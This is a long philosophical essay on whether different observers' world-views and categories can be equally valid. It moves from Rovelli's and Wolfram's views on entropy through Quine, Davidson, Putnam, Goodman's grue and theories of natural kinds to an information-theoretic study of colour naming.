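Entropy, in the sense he uses, measures how many detailed states share the same summary. In the box of ten balls, "five on the left" has a higher entropy than "none on the left" because it covers 252 arrangements instead of one. A system that starts in a small group of states will almost certainly move into a larger one, which is why milk mixes into coffee and doesn't unmix. We observe that entropy was lower in the past, but the same reasoning suggests that it should have been higher, because the basic laws of motion work equally well in reverse. Physicists usually explain the lower entropy by supposing that the universe began in a very unusual state.

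Rovelli suggests that the unusual thing may be our connection to the universe. To put numbers on his example, suppose a box holds twenty balls, and ten of them happen to be on the right at noon. Call these yellow. By one o'clock they have mixed with the rest, and about five are on the left. An observer affected only by the average position of the yellow balls will find that entropy has risen. Now suppose that ten balls are on the left at one o'clock, and call these red, though some may also be yellow. At noon the red balls were probably spread over both halves, so for an observer affected only by their average position, entropy is lower at one o'clock than at noon. If the past is the direction in which entropy is lower, the red observer's past is the yellow observer's future, even though both are observing the same balls following the same paths.

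Rovelli argues that the physical connection between two systems determines which summary matters, so nobody can reverse time by choosing a different one. What he knows about the molecules in a cup of tea does not make it cool. The same air has one entropy when it pushes on a single piston and another when it pushes on two pistons, with filters that let oxygen through to one and nitrogen to the other. The Earth receives energy from the Sun and radiates the same amount back into space at lower frequencies, spread over more photons. Life depends on the energy and frequency of this light but not on the exact phase of each wave, and the entropy defined by energy and frequency increases.

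The philosopher David Albert objected that the balls are too convenient an example, because Rovelli's model has an observer for every possible selection of balls, while nature has only a few basic forces. Rovelli answers that a few forces allow countless kinds of interaction. For instance, light is a single electromagnetic phenomenon, and our eyes extract just three quantities from it. He accepts that he now has to explain a special observer instead of a special universe, but he thinks this is easier, because memory and evolution require rising entropy and only such an observer could be alive to ask the question.

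The model shows that some observer will see entropy increase, but not that we are that observer. *Pre-big-bang black-hole remnants and the past low entropy* (2018) acknowledges that the original proposal did not make clear in what sense we belong to a special enough part of the universe. In *Where was past low-entropy?*, Rovelli (2018) traces most of the irreversibility we see to the rapid expansion of the early universe, a conclusion he considers solid. He presents the perspectival explanation as one of several tentative answers to why entropy was low to begin with.

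### Different observers, different laws

Wolfram goes further than Rovelli. In his theory, the universe is part of the "ruliad", the combined result of all possible computations, and observers sample tiny parts of it. He claims that the main laws of twentieth-century physics follow from two features of observers like us, our limited capacity for computation and our belief that we persist through time. He suggests that an alien intelligence very different from us might sample other parts of the ruliad and "deduce different laws".

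Wolfram's simplest example in *What Ultimately Is There?* (2026) is the second law of thermodynamics, the law that entropy increases. He argues that gas molecules appear to become more and more random only because we can't calculate what each one is doing. An observer with unlimited computing power could calculate this and wouldn't believe in the law.

Such an observer wouldn't need the second law to predict the gas's behavior, but that doesn't make the law false. If it calculated the temperature of a cup of tea over time, it would find, as we do, that the tea cools. Rovelli's remark about the tea applies here too. Our limited computing power explains why we rely on temperature and entropy, but it doesn't show that the second law exists because of us.

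The larger claim about aliens is hard to test. We can examine the physics only of observers like us, so a failure to find different laws wouldn't count against it. The ruliad also contains every possible computation, so it is hard to name an observation that would rule it out. In a post on Wolfram's online forum, Nodu Agga quotes the reply from Wolfram's project that asking how to falsify the framework is like asking how to prove that calculus could not be a model for physics. That is a reasonable defence of a mathematical tool, but it gives up the claim to have discovered something about the universe until someone derives a specific prediction from the framework. Scientific American's *Physicists Criticize Stephen Wolfram’s ‘Theory of Everything’* found that physicists were mostly unreceptive.

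### From one scale to another

Two descriptions aren't rivals if we can derive one from the other. The tiny physicist's rule follows from Newton's equation when the mass is small enough to ignore. We can't derive Newton's equation from the rule, because the rule doesn't mention mass. Two bacteria of the same size and shape would respond identically to the same push even if one were twice as dense. Newton's equation also works for whales, where the rule fails badly. It covers much more than the rule does, so the two are not equally valid as accounts of how things move.

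Dennett shows that a larger-scale description can be derived from a smaller-scale one and still be approximate. In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, each square on a grid is either on or off. At every tick, a square with exactly three of its eight neighbours on comes on or stays on. A square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it was, and any other square goes off or stays off. The squares don't move, but a certain pattern of five "on" squares, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four ticks. "Gliders travel diagonally" follows from the rule for squares, but only if nothing gets in the way, because a stray "on" square can destroy a glider.

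In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and similar objects. One estimate for the size of a self-reproducing machine that contains a general-purpose computer is about ten trillion squares. Predicting the chess computer's next move from the squares would mean following trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of ticks, while a chess player could just look for a good move. The player's prediction might be wrong if the program plays badly or debris breaks the machine, whereas the calculation from the squares is always right. But an observer with limited time may only be able to use the chess description.

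Time's direction is harder to derive from the small-scale laws. *Space time and the passage of time* (2012) argues that no local coarse-graining can produce an arrow of time from laws that are the same in both directions. The derivation also needs a fact about how the universe began or, if Rovelli is right, about how we are connected to it.

The yellow and red observers also cannot work out each other's averages from their own, though anyone who knew the position of every ball could work out both. Their descriptions are equally accurate and neither covers more than the other, so this is the best case so far for calling different views equally valid. But the descriptions are about different balls, and the observers disagree about which time came first in the way that two people on opposite sides of the Earth disagree about which way is up.

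## Whether two world-views can differ and both be right

People who call two world-views "equally valid" may mean that both are true, that both predict equally well, or that each is the best one for its holder's purposes. These don't always go together. A sailor navigating by the stars does well to treat them as lights on the inside of a sphere that turns around the Earth. This picture is false, but it suits navigation better than an accurate map of the galaxy would. A forester and a tax inspector can both describe the same wood truthfully, although their descriptions predict different things. The heat program and the photograph program predicted equally well for the original four mugs, although dark glaze has nothing to do with why people blow on a drink.

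Two accounts can both be true in a weak sense if they describe different things, or the same thing in different units. Relativists usually make the stronger claim that two accounts can contradict each other and both be right.

### Rival theories with the same evidence

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that no experiment tests a hypothesis on its own. A prediction follows from the hypothesis only with the help of many other assumptions, so when the prediction fails, scientists can choose whether to give up the hypothesis or one of the assumptions. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and in 1915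 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory.

Different theories can fit the same evidence, which philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by evidence. If the theories fit only the evidence collected so far, the remedy is to collect more. Quine also thought that two theories could conflict and yet agree with every possible observation.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described such a case in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). In a two-dimensional version, creatures live on a flat disc that is warm in the middle and colder towards the edge. Everything on the disc, including the creatures and their rulers, shrinks in the same proportion as it cools. At a distance *r* from the centre of a disc of radius *R*, an object is 1 − *r*²/*R*² times its size at the centre. For a disc of radius 10 metres, this gives the following figures.

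| True distance from centre (m) | Size of things there | Distance the creatures measure (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 5.5 |
| 9 | 19% | 14.7 |
| 9.9 | 2% | 26.5 |
| 9.99 | 0.2% | 38.0 |

The creatures' steps shrink as they walk outwards, so they never reach the edge, and most of them conclude that their world is infinite. If light bends as Poincaré specified, they will also find that the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Suppose one of them disagrees, and believes that the world is finite and flat and that everything in it shrinks as it moves outwards. Her theory predicts the same result as the majority's for every measurement.

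The two theories are therefore equally good at prediction. They can't both be true if "finite" means the same in each. Poincaré's own answer was that geometry is a convention, so the dissident and her neighbours are stating the same facts with different definitions of length, and should use whichever is more convenient. Someone who believes in distances that don't depend on rulers will answer that one theory is true and that the creatures can never find out which. (The table's first column takes the dissident's side.)

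Two theories can appear to conflict only because they use words differently. In "On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World" (1975), Quine imagined exchanging the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory of physics. The new version contradicts the old one, but it makes the same predictions, and we wouldn't call it a rival. A serious example of rival theories with the same predictions would be a pair that no such rewording could reconcile, and Quine didn't claim to have a clear one. He wavered between calling both theories in such a pair true and reserving the word for our own.

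The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected in 1991 that nobody can make a final list of possible observations, because new instruments and background theories keep making new tests possible. That is a good reason to doubt most claims that evidence can never decide between two scientific theories, though it doesn't help the creatures on the disc decide between theirs.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

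Quine extended the problem to translation in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist visiting people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "attached rabbit part" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but only after translating the word for "same". A colleague who prefers "rabbit part" can translate that word as "belongs to the same animal as". Quine concluded that several complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers do, and that there is no further fact about which manual is right.

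Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, replied in 1975 that the way speakers combine words narrows the choice of translations. If they won't say "white gavagai" of a brown rabbit with a white foot, then "gavagai" probably doesn't mean "rabbit part", because the foot is a white rabbit part. A translator can still keep "rabbit part" by translating "white" as "part of a white animal". Each such change makes the translation manual more complicated, which is evidence against it unless, like Quine, one thinks there is no fact about which manual is correct.

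The linguist and the speakers pass the sorting test because they apply their words to the same scenes. The example shows that passing the test doesn't settle which kinds of thing are in the speakers' ontology. But it is a poor example of contradictory truths, because "there is a rabbit" and "there is a stage of a rabbit's life" are true on the same occasions, and a person can consistently believe both.

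### Scientific revolutions

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn drew his examples in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) from real changes of theory. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, because they move against the background of the stars, but did not count the Earth. After him, a planet was something that orbits the Sun, so the Earth became one and the Sun and Moon no longer were. Kuhn called theories on either side of such a change "incommensurable", meaning that the two sides share no neutral vocabulary in which to state everything that each believes. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) quotes a passage in which he gives "force", "mass", "element", "compound" and "cell" as other words whose connection with nature has shifted.

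Kuhn claimed that world-views differ, but not that they are equally good. He thought later theories were better than earlier ones at solving puzzles, and he called himself a believer in scientific progress. But he doubted whether this progress brings scientists closer to a single true account of nature.

### Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes

A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts that is supposed to organise experience, and that may differ from one mind, culture or period to another. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, noticed something odd about the people who believe in such differences. Kuhn is very good at describing how things were before a scientific revolution, but he does it in the language we have used since. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Hopi language contained a metaphysics that could not be "calibrated" with English, and then explained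 in English what Hopi sentences meant. Davidson argues that nobody can make good sense of the idea of a different scheme. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Two people have different conceptual schemes only if they speak languages that neither can translate into the other.
2. To believe in a scheme wholly different from ours, we would need a reason to call something a language although we could translate none of it.
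3. There is no such reason.
4. So we cannot make sense of a wholly different scheme.
5. We can recognise a partial failure of translation only if we already agree about a great deal.
6. Given that agreement, nothing forces us to put a remaining difference down to concepts and not to beliefs.
7. So we cannot make sense of a partly different scheme either.

The third step needs the most support. Believers in schemes might answer that something we can't translate is still a language if it organises the world or experience. Davidson replies that only a collection of things can be organised. Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and someone told to organise the closet without touching its contents wouldn't know what to do. So a language that organises the world has to pick out separate things in it. If we recognise those things too, we can begin to translate.

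Believers might answer instead that something is a language if its sentences fit the evidence. But Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is simply a true theory. A scheme different from ours would then have to be "largely true but not translatable". He thinks we can't apply this description because we don't understand truth in a language independently of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed that a theory of truth for a language must imply, for each sentence of that language, a statement like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the German, so a theory of truth for a foreign language has to include a way of translating it.

 

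Tarski's test applies to theories of truth stated in a language we know. It rules out stating such a theory for a language we can't translate, but it doesn't follow that the sentences of that language aren't true.

For partial failures, Davidson starts from an everyday case. Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. If a ketch sails by and a friend admires the "yawl", she may have misjudged the position of the mast, or she may use the word differently. If she has good eyesight and a clear view, we usually decide that she uses the word differently. We can't work out what someone means without assuming a good deal about what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what they mean, so we have to begin by assuming that they are right about most things. Philosophers call this policy charity.

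The same reasoning applies to astronomers before Copernicus. We can say they had a false belief about the Earth or a different concept of a planet, and Davidson thinks no principle settles which. He doesn't conclude that everyone shares a single scheme, because he thinks that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being one either.

### Having concepts and being translatable by us

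Kuhn answered Davidson in 1983 that learning a language is not the same as translating it. A historian can learn to use the word "phlogiston" as eighteenth-century chemists did, and can teach readers to use it, without finding a modern word that means the same. Children learn their first language with nothing to translate it into. Learning therefore gives us a reason, independent of translation, to call something a language. The third step of Davidson's argument denies that we have such a reason. Kuhn's argument doesn't show that anyone could learn a language that had nothing in common with ours.

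The argument also applies only to creatures with a language. A bee has no language to translate, but it has concepts in the broad sense, and the groups it sorts flowers into by ultraviolet light don't translate into the colours a person sees. We can describe this failure because we have other ways to identify the flowers and the light, as Davidson would expect of a partial failure. The bee's concepts still differ from ours, and we can't redescribe that difference as one of opinion.

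Thomas Nagel raised a more general objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He asks us to imagine people whose mental age is permanently nine. There are many truths they could never understand. There might also be beings as far beyond us as we are beyond those people, who understand things we never could. Nagel attributes to Davidson the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of, and he regards this view as a form of idealism.

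Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, replies that this explains why the idealist view is hard to believe but doesn't address Davidson's reason for his claim, which is the appeal to Tarski. He also thinks Nagel has misread Davidson. Suppose a child who knows how to play chess watches a player resign, and the winner explains that she could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child has every concept in the explanation, such as "king" and "move", but can't follow it and never will. So a language may express a truth that some of its speakers can't grasp. Edward suggests that superior beings might likewise state truths that someone could translate into English but no human could understand, which Davidson can accept.

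The chess example works because the child lacks only the ability to follow a long chain of reasoning. Other cases involve missing concepts. In 1800 English had no word for ultraviolet light, and someone translating from a language that had one would have had to add it. If English has to stay as it is, the claim that it can express any truth was false in 1800 and is probably false today. The claim is much more plausible if English may grow without limit, but then a learner's concepts could be translatable in principle and still be very different from ours now.

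### Three objects or seven

Putnam (1990), in *Realism with a Human Face*, argues that two world-views can differ and both be right even when it is easy to translate between them. Imagine a world that contains only three individuals, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap would say that it contains three objects. Some Polish logicians developed mereology, a theory of parts and wholes in which any two objects together make up a further object. For them the world also contains *x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₁ + *x*₃, *x*₂ + *x*₃ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃, which makes seven objects. In general, *n* individuals make 2ⁿ − 1 objects, because each individual can be in or out of a combination and the empty combination doesn't count.

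Suppose that *x*₁ is red and *x*₂ is black. The Polish logician accepts the sentence "There is an object which is partly red and partly black", because *x*₁ + *x*₂ is such an object. Putnam invents a Professor Antipode, who insists that the sentence is false. He finds such an object as absurd as one made of his nose and the Eiffel Tower. Carnap would have said that the two sides have chosen different languages and that either choice is permissible. Putnam agrees, and holds that two statements can be incompatible at face value and both be true.

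The natural reply is that the two counts are compatible, just as one grocer can count twelve eggs and another can count one box. The two sides use "object" in different senses: Carnap counts individuals and the Polish logician counts combinations. Each side's claims are easy to translate into the other's terms. The Polish logician's "There are seven objects" becomes "There are seven ways to choose one or more of the individuals", and Carnap's "There are three objects" becomes "There are three objects with no smaller parts". The sentence about the partly red and partly black object becomes "There is a red object and there is a black object", which Carnap accepts too.

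Putnam rejects the reply because he thinks ideas like "same meaning" aren't precise enough to support it. He lists seven possible verdicts on the sentence about the two-coloured object and its translation, such as that the two sentences are logically equivalent, that they have the same truth value but different meanings, or that one is true and the other false. He thinks there is no fact about which verdict is correct. He doesn't think adopting Davidson's standards for translation helps either. An ordinary translator wouldn't offer "There is a red object and there is a black object" as the meaning of the Polish logician's sentence. If Carnap's language contains no better translation, and every meaningful sentence must be translatable into one's own language, then the Polish logician is talking nonsense. Putnam takes this to show that a person can have more than one home language.

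He is probably right about that, since anyone who has followed the example can now count in both ways. But the deflationary reply needs only a rule that turns each side's true sentences into sentences the other accepts, not a precise theory of meaning, and Putnam himself says such a rule is easy to give. Once we have it, neither side knows anything about the three individuals that the other doesn't.

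Part of Putnam's case survives this reply. His main target was the belief that the world itself supplies one correct use of "exist", and the example gives no reason to think that it does. Professor Antipode could borrow a strategy from Quine and call talk of combinations a useful make-believe, much as some philosophers treat numbers as convenient shorthand for sets. But he would need a reason to think that the world itself is divided the way he divides it to show that this is more than a preference for a smaller vocabulary. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Putnam, early and late, denied that there is a uniquely correct representation of things. Critics think this denial leads him back to the schemes that Davidson attacked, and *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content* argues that his position is largely unsatisfactory because it depends on them.

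### Many versions, many worlds

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman went further in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978). He observed that we describe things through "versions", such as physics, everyday talk about objects, or a style of painting. A geometer may define lines as sets of points, or points as the places where lines cross. An astronomer may say the Earth moves around the Sun, while a person watching the sunset may say the Sun moves. Goodman thought some versions are right and others wrong, but right versions can conflict. Since no single world could make conflicting statements true, he concluded that such statements are true of different worlds, and that people make these worlds by making versions. He called this position irrealism.

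We can avoid this conclusion by saying what each motion is relative to. The Sun moves relative to the horizon, and the Earth moves relative to the Sun. Both statements are true of the same world. Goodman replied that a world without any frames of reference would have no motion or anything else left to describe. But an observer can describe how things look from every frame without removing any of them.

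The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that nobody made the stars. Goodman answered that we make a star the way we make a constellation, by drawing one boundary rather than another. This reasonably explains why we count the Big Dipper as one thing, but not how drawing boundaries could have made hydrogen burn billions of years before anyone drew them.

### Perspectival realism

A middle position is that there is only one world, but every description of it comes from some perspective. In *Perspectival Realism*, Massimi (2022) asks how someone can be a realist about science while accepting that scientists always work from a particular historical and cultural situation. She draws on nuclear physics, climate science and developmental psychology, where researchers often use several models side by side. In her view, a model is an "inferential blueprint" that scientists use to work out what is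 possible, and it doesn't have to match its subject in every detail.

Physicists use two models of the atomic nucleus that contradict each other if taken literally. In the liquid-drop model, protons and neutrons jostle one another like molecules in a drop of water. Physicists use it to estimate how much energy holds a nucleus together and to explain how a heavy one splits. In the shell model, each particle moves almost independently in its own orbit, which explains why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 20, 50 or 82, are unusually stable. A perspectival realist can say that neither model is literally true but that both support reliable conclusions about the same nuclei. She believes in the regular connections that scientists keep finding from different perspectives.

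The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty has questioned whether this leaves anything perspectival about the facts. If a nucleus behaves like a drop under some conditions and like a set of shells under others, that is true of the nucleus from any perspective. In the early 1950s the physicists Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson combined features of the drop and shell models into one model. Perspectival realism is more convincing as an account of how people with limited means find things out than as a claim that the truth varies with perspective.

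### What each argument supports

Davidson's argument supports none of the three meanings of "equally valid", because it is against the idea of a conceptual scheme that we could never translate. The other arguments differ in which of these meanings they support.

| Argument | Both true | Equally good at prediction | Each best for its holder's purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdetermination | Only if the theories are rewordings of each other | Yes, for the evidence considered | Convenience may decide between them |
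| Gavagai | Yes, without contradiction | Yes | No bearing |
| Kuhn's incommensurability | No | No, later theories solve more puzzles | No direct support |
| Putnam's three individuals | Yes, once each side explains "object" | Yes | Yes, either language may be handier |
| Goodman's versions | Yes, once each names its frame | Not in general | Yes |
| Massimi's perspectival realism | Not as literal pictures | No, each does better on its own questions | Yes |

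Putnam and Goodman both wanted to show that some truths remain incompatible after such explanations, but their examples don't show this. The case that different views can each be best for their holders is much stronger, and it doesn't require the world to be different for each holder.

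## What fixes a category: the world or the sorter's needs

There are a vast number of ways to group any collection of things, and most are useless. Two arguments from the twentieth century suggest that experience alone can't teach a learner which ones to use, because the learner has to decide what counts as "going together" before it can notice that some things do and others don't.

### Green and grue

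In *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955), Goodman asks when one observation is evidence about the next. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is a reason to think other pieces will, but if one man in a lecture room is a third son, that is no reason to think the other men there are. The two inferences have the same form, so the difference must lie in the categories.

His main example is the invented word "grue", which is defined using a future time *t*, such as the last midnight of this century. A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If a generalisation is supported simply by the cases that fit it, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have equal support. But the first implies that emeralds first examined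 after *t* will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

One could object that "grue" isn't a proper property because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answers by adding a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before *t* and green otherwise.

| | Examined before *t* | Not examined before *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Green things | grue | bleen |
| Blue things | bleen | grue |

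Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", and would complain that our word mentions a time. Each vocabulary translates perfectly into the other, and until *t* the speakers of both will agree about every emerald they examine. So neither the sorting test nor the translation test can show which speakers have the sensible concept.

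The philosophers Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein replied in 1960 that we can see whether something is green without knowing the date, whereas a user of "grue" would have to check a calendar. This difference helps to explain why creatures with our eyes have the word "green", but it is a fact about us that the record of past emeralds doesn't contain. Goodman wrote, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." His own solution was to prefer "green" because people have relied on it in many past predictions and on "grue" in hardly any. On that view, a community with a different history might be entitled to different categories.

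### The ugly duckling

Similarity has the same problem, even though green things look alike and grue things don't. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that any two things are as similar as any other two unless we decide beforehand that some features matter more than others. This is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

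Suppose three birds are by a river. Swan A is white and on the left bank, swan B is white and on the right bank, and the duckling is grey and on the right bank. A predicate is anything that is either true or false of each bird. If we count predicates that are true of exactly the same birds as one predicate, there are 2³ = 8 predicates.

| Predicate | Swan A | Swan B | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
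| White | yes | yes | no |
| On the right bank | no | yes | yes |
| Grey or on the left bank | yes | no | yes |
| On the left bank | yes | no | no |
| White and on the right bank | no | yes | no |
| Grey | no | no | yes |
| A bird | yes | yes | yes |
| Grey and on the left bank | no | no | no |

All three animals share "a bird". The two swans also share "white", swan B and the duckling share "on the right bank", and swan A and the duckling share "grey or on the left bank". Every pair therefore shares exactly two predicates.

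With four things there are 16 predicates, and any two of the things share four. A predicate that is true of both members of a pair can be true or false of each of the other two things, which gives 2 × 2 possibilities. In general, any two of *n* things share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates.

Whether a predicate looks artificial depends on which predicates we take as basic, so we can't rule out "grey or on the left bank" just because it looks as artificial as "grue". Someone who took that predicate and "white" as basic could define "on the right bank", for these three birds, as "not both white and grey-or-on-the-left", and our predicate would then look artificial to them.

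The tie disappears if some predicates count more than others. If "white" counts three times and everything else once, the two swans score 4 and the other pairs score 2. If "on the right bank" counts three times instead, swan B and the duckling become the closest pair. So how similar two things are to a learner depends on how it weights their features, and those weights cannot come from counting features.

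The same difficulty applies to learning programs. The computer scientist Cullen Schaffer showed in 1994 that no learning procedure does better than guessing on cases it hasn't seen, when results are averaged over every possible rule linking inputs to yes-or-no answers. A procedure that does better in practice has built-in biases that suit the problems it is used on.

### Where the weights come from

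In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine traced the weights to "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will later respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that without an innate sense of similarity no creature could form a habit, because every stimulus would be equally like every other. He thought natural selection had probably produced this sense, and that people revise it as they grow up and again when they take up science, as when they stop counting whales as fish.

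This is a good explanation of why people and animals generalise as they do. It doesn't show that they are right, because creatures born with a sense of grue would have had exactly the same success so far. Quine knew that he was using induction to explain induction, and accepted that. On his account, the weights also depend on the species. Bees space colours differently from us, and both spacings have survived natural selection.

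The American philosopher David Lewis thought the world itself determines how much weight each property gets. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he proposed that a few properties, probably including mass and electric charge, are perfectly natural, and that things that share them really are alike. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. "Grue" is less natural than "green" because its definition includes everything in the definition of "green", plus blue and a time. For Lewis, this ranking doesn't depend on which words someone grew up with, because the definitions have to start from the perfectly natural properties.

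Nobody can directly inspect Lewis's list of fundamental properties. Our best evidence for it is physics, but physicists prefer theories that are simple in the vocabulary they already have. A definition of "green" in terms of mass and charge would also be enormously long, so Lewis's account gives little support to everyday concepts, even if it ranks "green" as more natural than "grue".

Richard Boyd, another American philosopher, argued that many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because underlying causes keep them together. Swans have long necks, webbed feet and a certain way of nesting because they inherit these features and breed with one another. No single feature is essential, so Australia's black swans are still swans. Because the features have common causes, someone who sees a few of them can predict the rest.

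Boyd's account gives the most convincing answer to the grue problem. Emeralds are green because they contain traces of chromium or vanadium, which absorb much of the light of other colours. These metals affect the light in the same way whenever anyone first looks at the stone, and no known cause connects an emerald's colour with the date of its first examination. Goodman could reply that "in the same way" already assumes our vocabulary. That is true, but the same objection applies to all reasoning from experience, including the grue user's. Boyd's account also gives some reason to expect that very different learners will settle on many of the same categories. AI researchers call this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis.

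Causes overlap, however, and one thing can belong to many clusters. The British philosopher John Dupré concluded that there are many equally real ways of classifying the same things. He called this view "promiscuous realism". When he developed it, botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family because of their flowers, though they have since moved them. A cook groups them by their flavour, which comes from sulphur compounds and is no less real than the flowers. Crocodiles can also be grouped in more than one way, because they are more closely related to birds than to lizards but have bodies more like those of lizards.

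The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) calls a kind natural if it follows divisions that exist in nature rather than ones people draw to suit themselves. Dupré's examples suggest that this contrast is too sharp. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, notes that a class may be relevant to someone's purposes because of facts about nature, whether in the wild, on the farm or in the laboratory. A cook's interests explain why an onion's flavour matters, but the flavour itself comes from sulphur in the onion.

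The usual worry about Dupré's view is that it counts too many groupings as natural kinds. Magnus discusses this worry in a chapter of *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds* called "The menace of triviality". If every grouping that suits somebody were a natural kind, the term would exclude almost nothing. Boyd's condition excludes more, because it requires a grouping to support predictions about further cases. Grue things don't meet this condition, nor do the men in the lecture room. So the world rules out most groupings, and a learner's needs help decide which of the others the learner uses.

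### A language without objects

These accounts all assume that the world consists of things with properties, and try to say which properties matter. Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, questions that assumption in his book *Alien Structure* (2024). Familiar languages describe objects that have properties and stand in relations, and philosophers' theories of reality nearly always do the same. Eklund suspects this may reflect our languages more than the world.

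Eklund's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* cites a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which one language has no nouns. Instead of "The moon rose above the river", its speakers say something like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". This language still has familiar parts, chiefly verbs. In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) imagines a stranger language, whose words belong to none of our grammatical categories. Its speakers live on another planet and have successful science and technology. An explorer learns the language by living among them, as Kuhn's historian learns to use "phlogiston". Her hosts learn when to use our sentences but find it incredible that reality could contain objects with properties.

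Eklund thinks such languages are possible, partly because it would be a surprising coincidence if every possible language resembled the ones we know. But it is hard to give an example. Suppose a language has only one type of word, and "Socrates Plato" is a complete sentence. If we explain that it means "Socrates stands in a certain relation to Plato", it is an ordinary statement in different words. If we can't explain it in familiar terms, a sceptic can ask whether it means anything. Eklund answers that this makes his point hard to prove by example but doesn't show that he is wrong.

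*Alien Structure* (Mahant, 2025), a review of the book, points out a further difficulty. If an unfamiliar grammar can express ordinary contents, then ordinary English sentences might express alien ones, and we need some way to tell when they do. Mahant mentions a suggestion by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that AI-generated text may have alien contents. It is hard to know what would count as evidence for their suggestion until someone says how to detect such contents.

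Eklund sets out several ways such a language might compare with ours as a description of reality. One of the two may be closer to the world's real structure, as Lewis thought "green" was closer than "grue". Reality may contain both structures, much as Dupré's onions have both flowers and a flavour. Or reality may have no structure of this kind, so that both languages describe it equally well, just as German can treat a bridge as feminine and Spanish as masculine without either being more accurate about bridges. Only in this last case would the choice between objects and their alien counterpart come entirely from the speakers. The success of the aliens' science wouldn't show which possibility is correct, since ours is equally successful.

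### Colour words in 111 languages

Human languages differ less than this, but they do group things differently, and colour words are the best-studied case. The spectrum has no gaps to show where one colour should end and the next begin. Yet in 1969 the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay proposed that languages add colour terms in a regular order, starting with dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue.

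Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, explain both the regularity and the variation as a compromise between simplicity and accuracy. In their model, a speaker sees a colour *U* and forms a slightly blurred idea of it, *M*. She says a word, *W*, and a listener uses the word to judge which colours are likely. The best vocabulary is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

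*F* = *I*(*M*; *W*) − *β* × *I*(*W*; *U*)

*I*(*M*; *W*) is the complexity of the vocabulary, the number of bits of information the word carries about the speaker's idea. *I*(*W*; *U*) is its accuracy, the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour. The weight *β*, which is at least 1, sets how much accuracy counts relative to complexity.

Suppose there are four equally common colours: red, orange, green and blue. The speaker might confuse red with orange, and green with blue. When she sees a colour, she gives it a probability of 75% and gives the other 25% to the colour she might confuse it with.

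| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| "Red or orange" and "green or blue" | 1 | 1 |
| "Red or blue" and "orange or green" | 1 | 0.19 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 |

The two vocabularies with two words are equally simple, but the one that groups easily confused colours together is about five times as accurate. Moving from that vocabulary to four words adds one bit of complexity but only 0.19 bits of accuracy, so it isn't worthwhile unless *β* is above about 5.3.

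To test the idea on real languages, Zaslavsky and colleagues used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips. They added English, and took the distances between colours from a standard model of human colour vision. For each language they looked for the value of *β* that brought it closest to the best possible vocabulary. The languages were on average only 0.18 bits from the optimum, and the average *β* was 1.03, which means that accuracy counted for only slightly more than simplicity. (These averages leave out fifteen languages with too few responses.)

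To test whether nearly any sensible vocabulary would come as close to the optimum, they made 39 artificial versions of each language by shifting all its color categories around the range of hues, so that the word for red might cover orange. The real version was closer to the optimum than every artificial one for 93% of the languages, and closer than most of them for the rest.

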